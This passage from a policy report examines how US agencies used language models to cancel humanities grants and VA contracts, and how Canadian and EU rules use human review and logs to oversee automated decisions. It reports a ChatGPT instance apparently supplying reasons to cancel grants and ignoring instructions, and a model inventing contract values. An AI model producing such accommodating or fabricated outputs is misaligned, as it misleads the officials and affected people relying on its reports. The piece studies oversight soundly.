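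Neither remedy would necessarily have stopped the flights. A waiting period would have made the departures plainly illegal, but enforcing it would have depended on the same officials who let the planes continue after Boasberg's order. For student records, Congress could require the software to hold each termination as pending until the notice period ended, so the delay would not depend on officials remembering or respecting it. ICE would still control the configuration, though, so a single administrator could change the notice period from 14 days to zero, and a court would need access to the audit log to find out in time.

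## US humanities grants, 2025: cancellations by chatbot and the record they left

In April 2025, two DOGE staff in their twenties cancelled more than 1,400 grants awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. They had asked ChatGPT about descriptions of grants, and their question and its answers survived in a spreadsheet. Some scholars argue that automation makes government easier to check because it leaves records like this one. This case partly supports them, since the spreadsheet helped a judge rule against the government. But an audit log helps a court only if someone has kept it and the court can obtain it, and the government did not hand over the spreadsheet for about nine months. ChatGPT's answers also explain only part of what DOGE did.

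### Ratings by staff, then by ChatGPT

Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan reconstructed the cancellations from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Normally, outside scholars and then staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) assess each proposal. A council of private citizens with humanities expertise then makes a recommendation, and with narrow exceptions the chairperson may not decide without it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the agency for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of earlier cancellations, where the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

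In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants made under President Biden and rated each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. An employee could have quietly protected a project by rating it "not applicable", though nothing suggests that anyone did. A superior would have struggled to tell such a rating from an honest judgement.

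Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Congress had expressly told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, so his search picked out some projects called for by law.

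Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain briefly in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. The sheet of descriptions and answers has 1,162 rows, including these:

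| Project | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses | It would give insight into Jewish thought |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building and waste rules | The industry had influenced city officials |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | It would preserve underrepresented voices |
| Digitising old medical books with movable flaps | It would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts" |

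The answer about plastics ended with the hashtag "#DEI" and ran to nearly 180 characters, so ChatGPT had not followed even the instruction on length. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. She had not tested this, and the wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost any study of people relates to diversity "at all". Fox could have found the problem by trying the question on a few grants and reading the answers.

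### A list much longer than the question required

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had helped to produce the combined list when he received it. On 31 March, Fox told him that they were under "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to hurry McDonald. On 1 April, McDonald emailed Fox that DOGE should spare any project whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Cavanaugh said DOGE worked quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations", which is a form of implementation slack.

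DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled about 97 percent of them. Those spared were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. DOGE marked a grant for cancellation if ChatGPT answered "yes", and usually cancelled it even if the answer was "no". McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". Wolfson testified that the DOGE staff had said they were also looking for grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the two men also said they were cutting grants that they believed added to the debt.

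An auditor who saw only the prompt and the answers would have misidentified the rule behind the cancellations. The prompt tested for DEI, but the people using it cancelled almost everything their predecessors had approved, with ChatGPT mainly supplying the reasons.

### Letters over another man's name

Fox sent the cancellation notices from an email address outside NEH. By the night of 2 April, he had delivered 1,208 of the 1,220 addressed to organisations. Each ended with McDonald's typed signature, which DOGE had added with his permission. One version cited a different presidential order, on shrinking the bureaucracy, and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It also claimed that the grant did not comply with its terms, although nobody had checked whether the recipient had broken them.

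The signature was still misleading people in May 2026, when *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (WTOP News, 2026) stated that McDonald had sent the letters. NEH's own staff could not have stopped the letters. The agency's chief information officer told one recipient that employees like him "didn't realize it was happening". McDonald could have refused to let DOGE use his name. DOGE might have sent the letters anyway, but if he had refused openly, 1,400 recipients and a court would have known that the person with legal authority over the grants had not cancelled them.

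### What the documents changed

Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued in May 2025. On 25 July, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations and stopped NEH from giving the money to anyone else. But she found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they would likely prove that DOGE acted without legal authority.

The government then submitted 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* gives the number as 23.) The documents contained nothing about how anyone had selected the grants or about AI. In December McMahon ordered the government to search properly and to make the officials available for questioning. It produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026. Another order in February required it to hand over 96 documents it had withheld.

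On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and that the cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. Ten months earlier she had taken a view of DOGE's authority that was less favourable to the challengers, so the documents mattered. The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had classified the projects by viewpoint. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", WTOP News reported.

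The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not order it to pay, because a claim for the money might belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The ruling came too late for some recipients' plans. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft, had a grant for the year ending on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. She said that NEH had required her to take leave from her university. During the case, the Authors Guild had told members that NEH would release no more money while the case lasted.

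The government appealed on 6 July. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in a similar case involving University of California researchers, which left in force an order restoring NEH and National Science Foundation grants, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The researchers' lawyers said those agencies had also chosen which grants to cancel by searching for keywords. The Court's refusal does not settle whether such cancellations are legal elsewhere. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that another appeals court had lifted an injunction against the same presidential orders.

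### The contract script at Veterans Affairs

DOGE also used a language model on contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer whom DOGE had placed there, wrote a script that sent the text of each contract to an OpenAI model and prompted it to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published the code and the prompts, after a source gave it the code and the list of flagged contracts.

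Outsiders could find the errors by reading the code. It sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model often assessed a contract without most of its text. The prompt included instructions to protect direct patient care and to flag work that the department's own employees could easily do. But it included no information about how many employees the department had or what they could do, so the model's assessments of what they could take on were guesses.

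The model also had to find each contract's value in the text, and it invented many of these values. It listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a false total of more than $37 billion, though some were worth about $35,000. Anyone using the list to find the largest savings would have started with the wrong contracts.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia admitted that the code made mistakes and said nobody should simply follow its recommendations. The department replied that its own staff had reviewed every contract before deciding. That may be true, as it had cancelled far fewer contracts than the script flagged. The code can't settle the matter, because it shows what the model recommended but not how much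 weight the reviewers gave it. Democrats in Congress had been asking the department for details of the cancelled contracts without success.

### The case that automation is easier to audit

One line of Lavingia's code proves that it read only the first few pages of each contract, whereas nobody could have proved afterwards that a tired official had done the same. The best argument for automated decisions as a check on government is that they leave this kind of evidence, and two groups of researchers have developed it.

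Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), proposed designing software so that an agency can prove it applied the same rule to everyone. The agency would fix its rule before seeing the cases and publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rule from outsiders but lets them detect any later change. It could then prove mathematically that it had applied that rule in each case, even if it had good reason to keep the rule secret. Kroll and his co-authors did not think publishing code was enough, since people can misread it and an agency can run different code.

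*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, applies a similar idea to bias. An official accused of discrimination can offer an innocent reason, and may not know her own motives. An investigator can test a program by giving it the same case twice with one detail changed and comparing the results. DOGE's review labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI. To test that result, an investigator could replace "Jewish" with "Ukrainian" in the description and ask ChatGPT again.

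Plaintiffs usually struggle to prove that officials chose people or projects by race, sex or religion, but in the humanities case Fox had typed a list of search terms that named some of the groups. McMahon could also treat the cancellations as one decision and let about 1,400 recipients sue as a class.

However, the most important fact was that DOGE cancelled almost every grant regardless of ChatGPT's answer, and the sealed-envelope method would not have exposed it. The spreadsheet also did not show who had made the decision. McMahon learned that from McDonald's emails and from the sworn testimony of Fox, Cavanaugh and the agency's leaders, much as she might have if they had sorted the grants by hand.

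### How the record can disappear

In both cases the public saw the record only because someone leaked it or forced its release. The humanities grant recipients had organisations that could pay for a year of litigation, and their case went to a judge who refused to accept 27 documents. A contractor who loses a small contract may not have that backing or get such a judge.

An agency can also stop making a record. Daniel Berulis worked on computer security at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In April 2025, he sent a disclosure to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, alleging that DOGE staff had received accounts with almost unlimited access and that his colleagues had been told not to log what those accounts did. He also reported finding monitoring tools switched off and about 10 gigabytes of data leaving the network, possibly including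 confidential case files. The agency denied giving DOGE access and said it had investigated and found no breach.

Nobody has publicly proved which account is right. A spike in outgoing traffic was part of Berulis's evidence that data had been removed, but it could have had another cause. Complete logs would have let investigators check. If somebody did switch the logs off, the missing records now make the agency's denial harder to disprove. The Treasury's logs survived, so auditors could establish on which days Marko Elez's account had permission to change payments.

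People can delete messages even more easily than they can switch off logs. In March 2025 senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat, and one of them had set some messages to disappear within weeks. When a watchdog group sued to preserve the chat, the CIA told the court that its director's phone no longer held the substantive messages. The public can read them only because the officials added a journalist by mistake. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the evidence in the humanities case included a text exchange from the personal phone of NEH's assistant chair, and an agency's chatbot log would not contain messages like these.

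### Rules that a later government can learn

Better records will not help much if officials learn to do harm without breaking the recorded rules. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this danger mathematically. A language model's output is uncertain, so a government using it for official decisions has to add thresholds, checklists and records until every proposed action either passes review or raises a flag. Peterson calls the boundary between actions that pass and actions that are flagged the alignment surface. The more consistent this boundary is, the more easily people inside the government can learn where it lies.

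A new president who wanted a licensing agency to harass his opponents without obviously breaking the law would ordinarily need the help of many officials. If a language model did the review, one aide could submit a draft policy, see why it failed, reword it and try again. If each version had a 5 percent chance of both passing and doing what the president wanted, twenty versions would give him a 64 percent chance of success. Repeated requests had the same effect in the Oakland calculation, but there an official might remember the previous request.

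In the model, a government bent on abuse can succeed by breaking the law openly or by finding something harmful that passes review. The chance that at least one method works is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × e^(−μ)

Here *F*₀ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds, and μ measures how easily the government can find a harmful action that passes review. μ grows with the share of decisions that AI reviews multiplied by how standardised the review is. Standardising the review lowers *F*₀, because violations become easier to spot, but raises μ. The following invented figures illustrate how the two effects combine when AI reviews every decision.

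| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half | 12.5% | 22% | 32% |
| Full | 0% | 39% | 39% |

Standardisation makes the country safer in the first round but less safe in the second. Peterson proves that such a reversal can occur if each further round does less to prevent open abuse. He also finds that pressure to save money can push a government past the safe point, and that later governments may only partly undo the change because rebuilding the system is expensive.

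This is a theoretical result, and no data yet show where the reversal occurs or whether any real agency has reached it. It also depends on clearer rules leaving plenty of doubtful cases to exploit, and Peterson accepts that the effect can vanish if they remove enough of those cases. DOGE bypassed the agency's review instead of learning to satisfy it, so the humanities grants are not an example of the reversal. But Fox did something similar on a small scale when he took grants that one review had cleared and asked ChatGPT a looser question to find reasons against them.

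In the model, records that auditors can read reduce the risk of abuse, but instant, predictable feedback to the officials who want an action approved increases it. Agencies often introduce both together. Peterson therefore recommends limiting how many versions political leaders can submit, separating the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy, and making harmful actions quick to reverse.

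### What an outside overseer needs

Auditors need access to more than the code. To reconstruct the humanities cancellations, an auditor would have needed the prompt, the model version, every description and answer, the final list, and the emails about who made the decision. McMahon could order people to produce these records, but she still did not get most of them until 2026. A rule could instead require agencies to file them with an auditor before sending out a mass cancellation. With those records, the auditor would have needed one day to discover that the letters gave a false reason.

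The agency must also keep the chatbot's answers, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time, and companies replace old models with new ones. The safest system would immediately copy each log entry to storage that the agency's own administrators cannot alter, and would halt the automated process if the copying stopped, so that nobody could keep running it with the log switched off. The log would not capture conversations on private phones, so an overseer also needs the power to question people under oath.

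An overseer's job must not depend on the officials under examination. Inspectors general investigate agencies from inside, but President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025, including the one at Veterans Affairs, before Lavingia wrote his script. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. GAO is better protected because it works for Congress, but it took a year to report on the Treasury and can only recommend changes to an agency.

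## Canada and the European Union: laws that require human review

Judge McMahon ruled on DOGE's use of ChatGPT thirteen months after the humanities grants were cancelled. Rules in Canada and the European Union should bring in a human reviewer much sooner, either before an automated decision takes effect or when someone complains about it. The reviewer can change the decision, which in principle restores some implementation slack because an official again stands between the order and the person it affects. But reviewers seldom have the time or independence to stop many decisions, and the most detailed of the rules will not apply until December 2027.

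### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's rule comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that manages the civil service. Its directives bind government departments without going through Parliament. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official to make one. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before launching a system, the department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. In the 2023 version, the levels have these consequences:

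| Level | Likely impact of the decision | Human role | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None required | Nobody |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | None required | Nobody |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | People intervene at specific points, and a human makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
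| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Same as level III | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists improvements to transparency, senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring. Some of the changes proposed the previous November would help reviewers. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) suggested that departments document every human override and use the record to find faults, and that people be able to override a system at any level. The proposals kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at levels III and IV, and the legal study *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) still gave this as the rule.

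The department assesses its own system. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Level III begins just above a score of 50 percent, and the tool deducts 15 percent from the score if the department does well enough on mitigation. A system that scored 55 percent for risk could therefore drop to level II, where the law does not require a human decision. The mitigation measures may be good, but they give the department a way to avoid that requirement, which is the strongest safeguard.

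Canada's immigration department uses software with a level II rating to sort applications for temporary visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the system's public documents, found that officers still make the final decision on every application, including all refusals, although the Directive doesn't require this at level II. The department doesn't tell these officers the sorting rules, so that the software won't influence their judgement. This is a reasonable precaution, but it would make it hard for them to notice if somebody changed the rules to put one country's applicants at the back of the queue.

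### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A refusal of welfare or a visa clearly qualifies. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, put their own case and contest the result.

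Governments will mostly rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Germany, for example, lets its authorities issue fully automated decisions where legislation allows it and the official would have had no discretion. In some countries a minister can make the necessary law by regulation, so the executive can use the exception without a vote in parliament.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by asking an employee to approve whatever the computer recommended. The word "solely" had seemed to allow this easier workaround. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused credit to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, who had a poor rating. SCHUFA disclosed the score but kept its weighting of the factors secret. It argued that Article 22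 did not apply to it because the lender made the decision.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the lender's decision counted, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it.

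A ministry that calculates fraud scores for local welfare offices could be in SCHUFA's position if the offices nearly always act on them. The Court's test is stricter than the American one, under which an agency can point to an official who looked only briefly at the recommendation. But the Court did not say how often an official must depart from a score to show that she does not draw strongly on it, and an agency whose officials change a few results each month may believe that is enough.

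Regulators have tried to define real human intervention. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) treats a decision as solely automated if no human intervenes meaningfully. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), lists what a reviewer needs: the power to change the decision, enough training to evaluate it, and independence in using their powers. In one of its examples, a prison officer must carry out a judge's decision based on a computer's prediction. The officer's involvement does not count as real intervention because he can't change the prediction or the decision.

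The EU's revision of its AI rules in July 2026 did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends three other regulations. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed rewriting Article 22 in a separate bill on data law. The bill would list the circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

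Britain inherited the GDPR when it left the EU, but it now allows most solely automated decisions by default, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention (*Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025). A minister can also define what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a government could meet the standard by changing the definition.

### The AI Act's overseers, postponed to 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed rules about reviewers. These rules apply to high-risk systems, including many that governments use for welfare, policing, asylum and visas. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot malfunctions and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard or reverse any result, and to halt the system with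 a stop button or similar control. The supplier must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used correctly.

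When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer missed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss one in 25. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, a false match can lead to detention or deportation. However, the EU or a national government can drop the second reviewer in these fields if its law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

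None of these duties applied in late 2026. They were due to start on 2 August that year, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems in use before the rules apply can get a further grace period. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply.

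### Enforcement and exemptions

The Canadian government enforces the Directive itself. A senior official in each department is responsible for following it, and the Treasury Board decides how to respond when an official doesn't. A person refused a visa can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal, but the Directive is an internal rule that ministers can rewrite without Parliament's approval.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to decisions about who may enter the country, so immigration officials have no general exemption. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists several bodies and systems that fall outside the Directive, including the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems. Under the guide, departments that use a national security system to make decisions about people should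 still follow as much of the Directive as they can, but they decide for themselves what would harm security. Departments can also ask an internal review board for an exception.

The Directive also excludes systems that only perform calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation. The guide's example is a program that rejects anyone under 18 because the regulations set that minimum age. The exclusion makes sense for an age limit, but an agency could describe a disputed formula in the same way, as Australian officials might have done with Robodebt's averaging.

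Independent data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They can order a public body to stop processing data. Each country decides whether they may also fine public bodies, and Germany generally does not allow it. EU law forbids governments to interfere with these authorities, so they should be a control point that is hard for an executive to capture. But Hungary abolished its data protection commissioner's office at the start of 2012, ending the commissioner's term more than two years early. The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in April 2014, when a new authority had already been operating for over two years.

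The GDPR does not cover national security. A separate directive governs the police. It lets national law authorise automated decisions that harm a suspect, as long as the suspect has at least a right to human intervention. Immigration offices remain under the GDPR for most of their work.

National regulators will enforce most of the AI Act, while the European Data Protection Supervisor will oversee the EU's own institutions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the main exemption, which covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, so a private contractor doing intelligence work is also exempt. Migration systems stay within the Act, but police and border authorities register theirs in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI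 Regulation enters into force* notes that the Omnibus strengthened the investigatory powers of the Commission's new AI Office, but that the office has no exclusive authority over systems for law enforcement, border management or the courts.

### What a reviewer could use to resist

Suppose software refuses a woman a visa because it has matched her to someone else with the same name. She needs an official to open her file, and the government has no reason to object, since it did not mean to refuse her. Now suppose instead that a minister has ordered the refusal of everyone from her country, and somebody has set the software to do this. An official who opens her file will find that the software worked correctly, and he can help her only by refusing to carry out the policy.

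The three rules were written mainly to address the first woman's problem. The second woman's problem requires a check on the executive, so someone must be able to refuse the government, and the refusal must be binding. The following table shows what each rule gives a reviewer who wants to refuse.

| | Canada, levels III and IV | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Makes the final decision | Must be able to change the result for the intervention to count | Can reverse a result or halt the system |
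| Time | No minimum | No minimum | "Necessary support", but no minimum |
| Information | Documentation and training | Nothing specified for the reviewer | The system's limits and help in interpreting results |
| Protection from reprisal | None | None | None |

Other laws partly fill the last row. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and Canada has a law protecting civil servants who disclose wrongdoing. But a reviewer who reverses 200 refusals in a week has not reported anything, so these laws don't protect her if her manager moves her to another job for being slow or inconsistent.

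An overseer who uses the stop button protects everyone at once, whereas most reviewers work in parallel and can each protect only the people whose files they receive. This makes the stop button look like the strongest of these powers, but the agency chooses who holds it, can replace her, and can order her successor to restart the system. Article 14 says that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, so an overseer who stopped a discriminatory policy could argue that she was doing her job. She would be refusing openly, however, and would need to convince a court or a regulator, probably after she had lost the post.

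Logging overrides makes covert resistance harder. The Canadian proposal to document overrides would help an auditor find a faulty system, but the record would also show a hostile superior which officials disagreed with the system most often. An agency could reduce this danger by letting only an outside auditor see the reviewers' names.

Some provisions alongside the review requirements restrain the executive more than the reviewers do. Canadian departments must publish their impact assessments and reassess a system if they significantly change what it does. A rule like that would have made it harder for ICE to change its detention tool, without telling anyone, so that it no longer recommended release. The AI Act goes further for police who want to search recorded images for a particular suspect's face. They must get authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or another authority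 whose decisions bind them. If it refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. The initial identification of a suspect is exempt. In other cases, someone outside the police force must agree, and the police cannot replace a judge who refuses.

### How often reviewers change the result

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The computer used 24 pieces of information, many of them from an interview with a clerk. Clerks could change the result, but official figures showed they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

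A low override rate can also mean that the computer is usually right. But if it had put just 5 percent of people in the wrong group, it would have made 500 mistakes for every 10,000 people, and the clerks would have changed 58 results. Even if every change was correct, at least 442 mistakes would have remained. The rate could also miss some resistance, because a clerk who entered a more favourable answer during the interview would not have needed to override the result.

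In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out in a statute, rather than a ministerial regulation, what data it collected for the system. That ruling, not the clerks, led the government to abandon the system the following year.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, published in 2023 by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, used three experiments in the Netherlands to test the common assumption that reviewers defer to computers because they trust machines more than people. The researchers gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert and measured how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm had no greater influence than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about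 the group concerned.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants also did not favour the algorithm over the expert, and the effect of stereotypes disappeared. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more careful. If so, training that uses real disasters might help, although the experiment did not test how long the effect would last.

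These results suggest that a reviewer's own preferences affect which errors she corrects. ICE officers, for example, usually rejected their tool's advice when it favoured release and accepted it when it favoured detention. The results do not show that reviewers catch errors, because people can defer too much to both computers and experts.

Later experiments are less encouraging about discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study led by Alexia Gaudeul at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports experiments in which about 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between candidates with the help of an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, some said they had put their company's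 interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the system.

Also in 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were not civil servants, and the hiring decisions were not real. An official with legal training deciding a real case might do better, but she would probably also have more cases and pressure from a manager to finish them.

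These studies all measured whether people notice bad advice. None put officials under pressure from superiors to approve it. That situation matters most for resistance, but it is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies let governments adopt faulty systems and then blame the front-line staff who failed to correct them. The evidence for the first conclusion is good for reviewers who see cases individually and have little time, but weaker for specialists with fewer cases and real authority, whom researchers have studied less.

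Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, described a related mistake, the MABA-MABA trap, which they named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to an automated process and expect to get the strengths of both. The combination can instead have new weaknesses, such as a reviewer who loses concentration because the machine is nearly always right. The three law professors wanted legislators to decide what the person is for. One purpose they listed was friction, which means slowing the process down. Friction in this sense is implementation slack, and a reviewer can provide it even if she never finds an error.

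European regulators have accepted much of this criticism. Guidance from the EDPS (2025) defined meaningful human oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, rather than a procedural formality. It rejected several common assumptions, including that human operators have the authority to decide and that they have a suitable way to override the system.

### Fifty seconds for each decision

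If a benefits office makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and has 20 people to review them, each reviewer must handle 500 cases. Working seven hours without a break, she has about 50 seconds for each one. That is enough time to check that the name and date of birth match, but not to telephone an employer, read a medical report or ask a lawyer whether the rule is legal.

If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each case, she would finish 42 a day, and the office would need about 240 reviewers instead of 20. The savings that led the agency to automate would probably disappear, so few agencies will choose reviews this long unless a law requires them.

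By the same arithmetic, one reviewer's refusal would achieve little. Suppose she decides that the policy is unlawful and refuses to approve anything. Her supervisor divides her 500 files among the other 19 reviewers. The office still processes every file, but the reviewers now have about 48 seconds for each case instead of 50.

Some agencies are short of even these few reviewers. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department official who wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". The remarks Will quoted are weak evidence about decisions on individual people, because they were about AI tasks in general and the safeguards Rojas asked for, such as analyzing the agency's networks beforehand, were mostly about computer security. But an agency that loses staff may also have fewer people to review those decisions.

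### Repairs to human review

The easiest improvement is to check whether human review has any effect. In a checklist for organisations that use automated decisions, EDPS (2026) recommended measuring how often reviewers override the system and how many of its errors they detect. The error detection rate is far more useful. An agency can measure it by slipping files with known mistakes into the reviewers' work. If reviewers catch 20 out of 100, they miss four-fifths of that kind of error, whatever the override rate. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because staff could meet it by changing results at random.

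This test works only for errors that the agency recognises. An agency that thinks averaged income proves a debt will not include debts calculated that way among the planted errors. An outside auditor would have to choose the test files, including some in which the software applies the agency's policy correctly but the result is unlawful.

Agencies could also protect applicants much better, at no extra cost, by giving reviewers fewer cases. Suppose 15 percent of the 10,000 decisions deny people something or take something away from them. If reviewers looked only at those, they would have more than five and a half minutes for each. The agency could approve the rest automatically, since few people object to receiving a benefit, and check a sample of them for fraud.

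A legal minimum review time of, say, five minutes for each adverse decision would limit 20 reviewers to 1,680 such decisions a day. An agency that suddenly decided to cut off 50,000 people would need about 30 working days, during which lawyers could go to court. The rule would recreate the delay of the old paper office for adverse decisions while leaving approvals fast. A government could get around it by hiring more reviewers, but hiring takes time and is easy to notice. It could also order reviewers to leave each file open for five minutes without reading it, but the delay would remain.

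Reviewers would also need protection. At ICE, officers had to give reasons only when they departed from the software's recommendation, which made it easier to agree. An agency could require a short reason for every adverse decision, even when the reviewer agreed with the software. A law could also forbid managers from punishing reviewers who override the software in good faith, though a reviewer who was reassigned might struggle to prove that the override was the reason.

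Green would shift the effort to before a system goes into use. An agency would have to show, with evidence, that the system was suitable and that the planned human oversight worked, and the public or its representatives would have to approve the plan. This would create a clearance point that covered every case at once. But it would depend on the agency being honest about what the system did, and Australian officials got Robodebt past their Cabinet by leaving the averaging out of the proposal.

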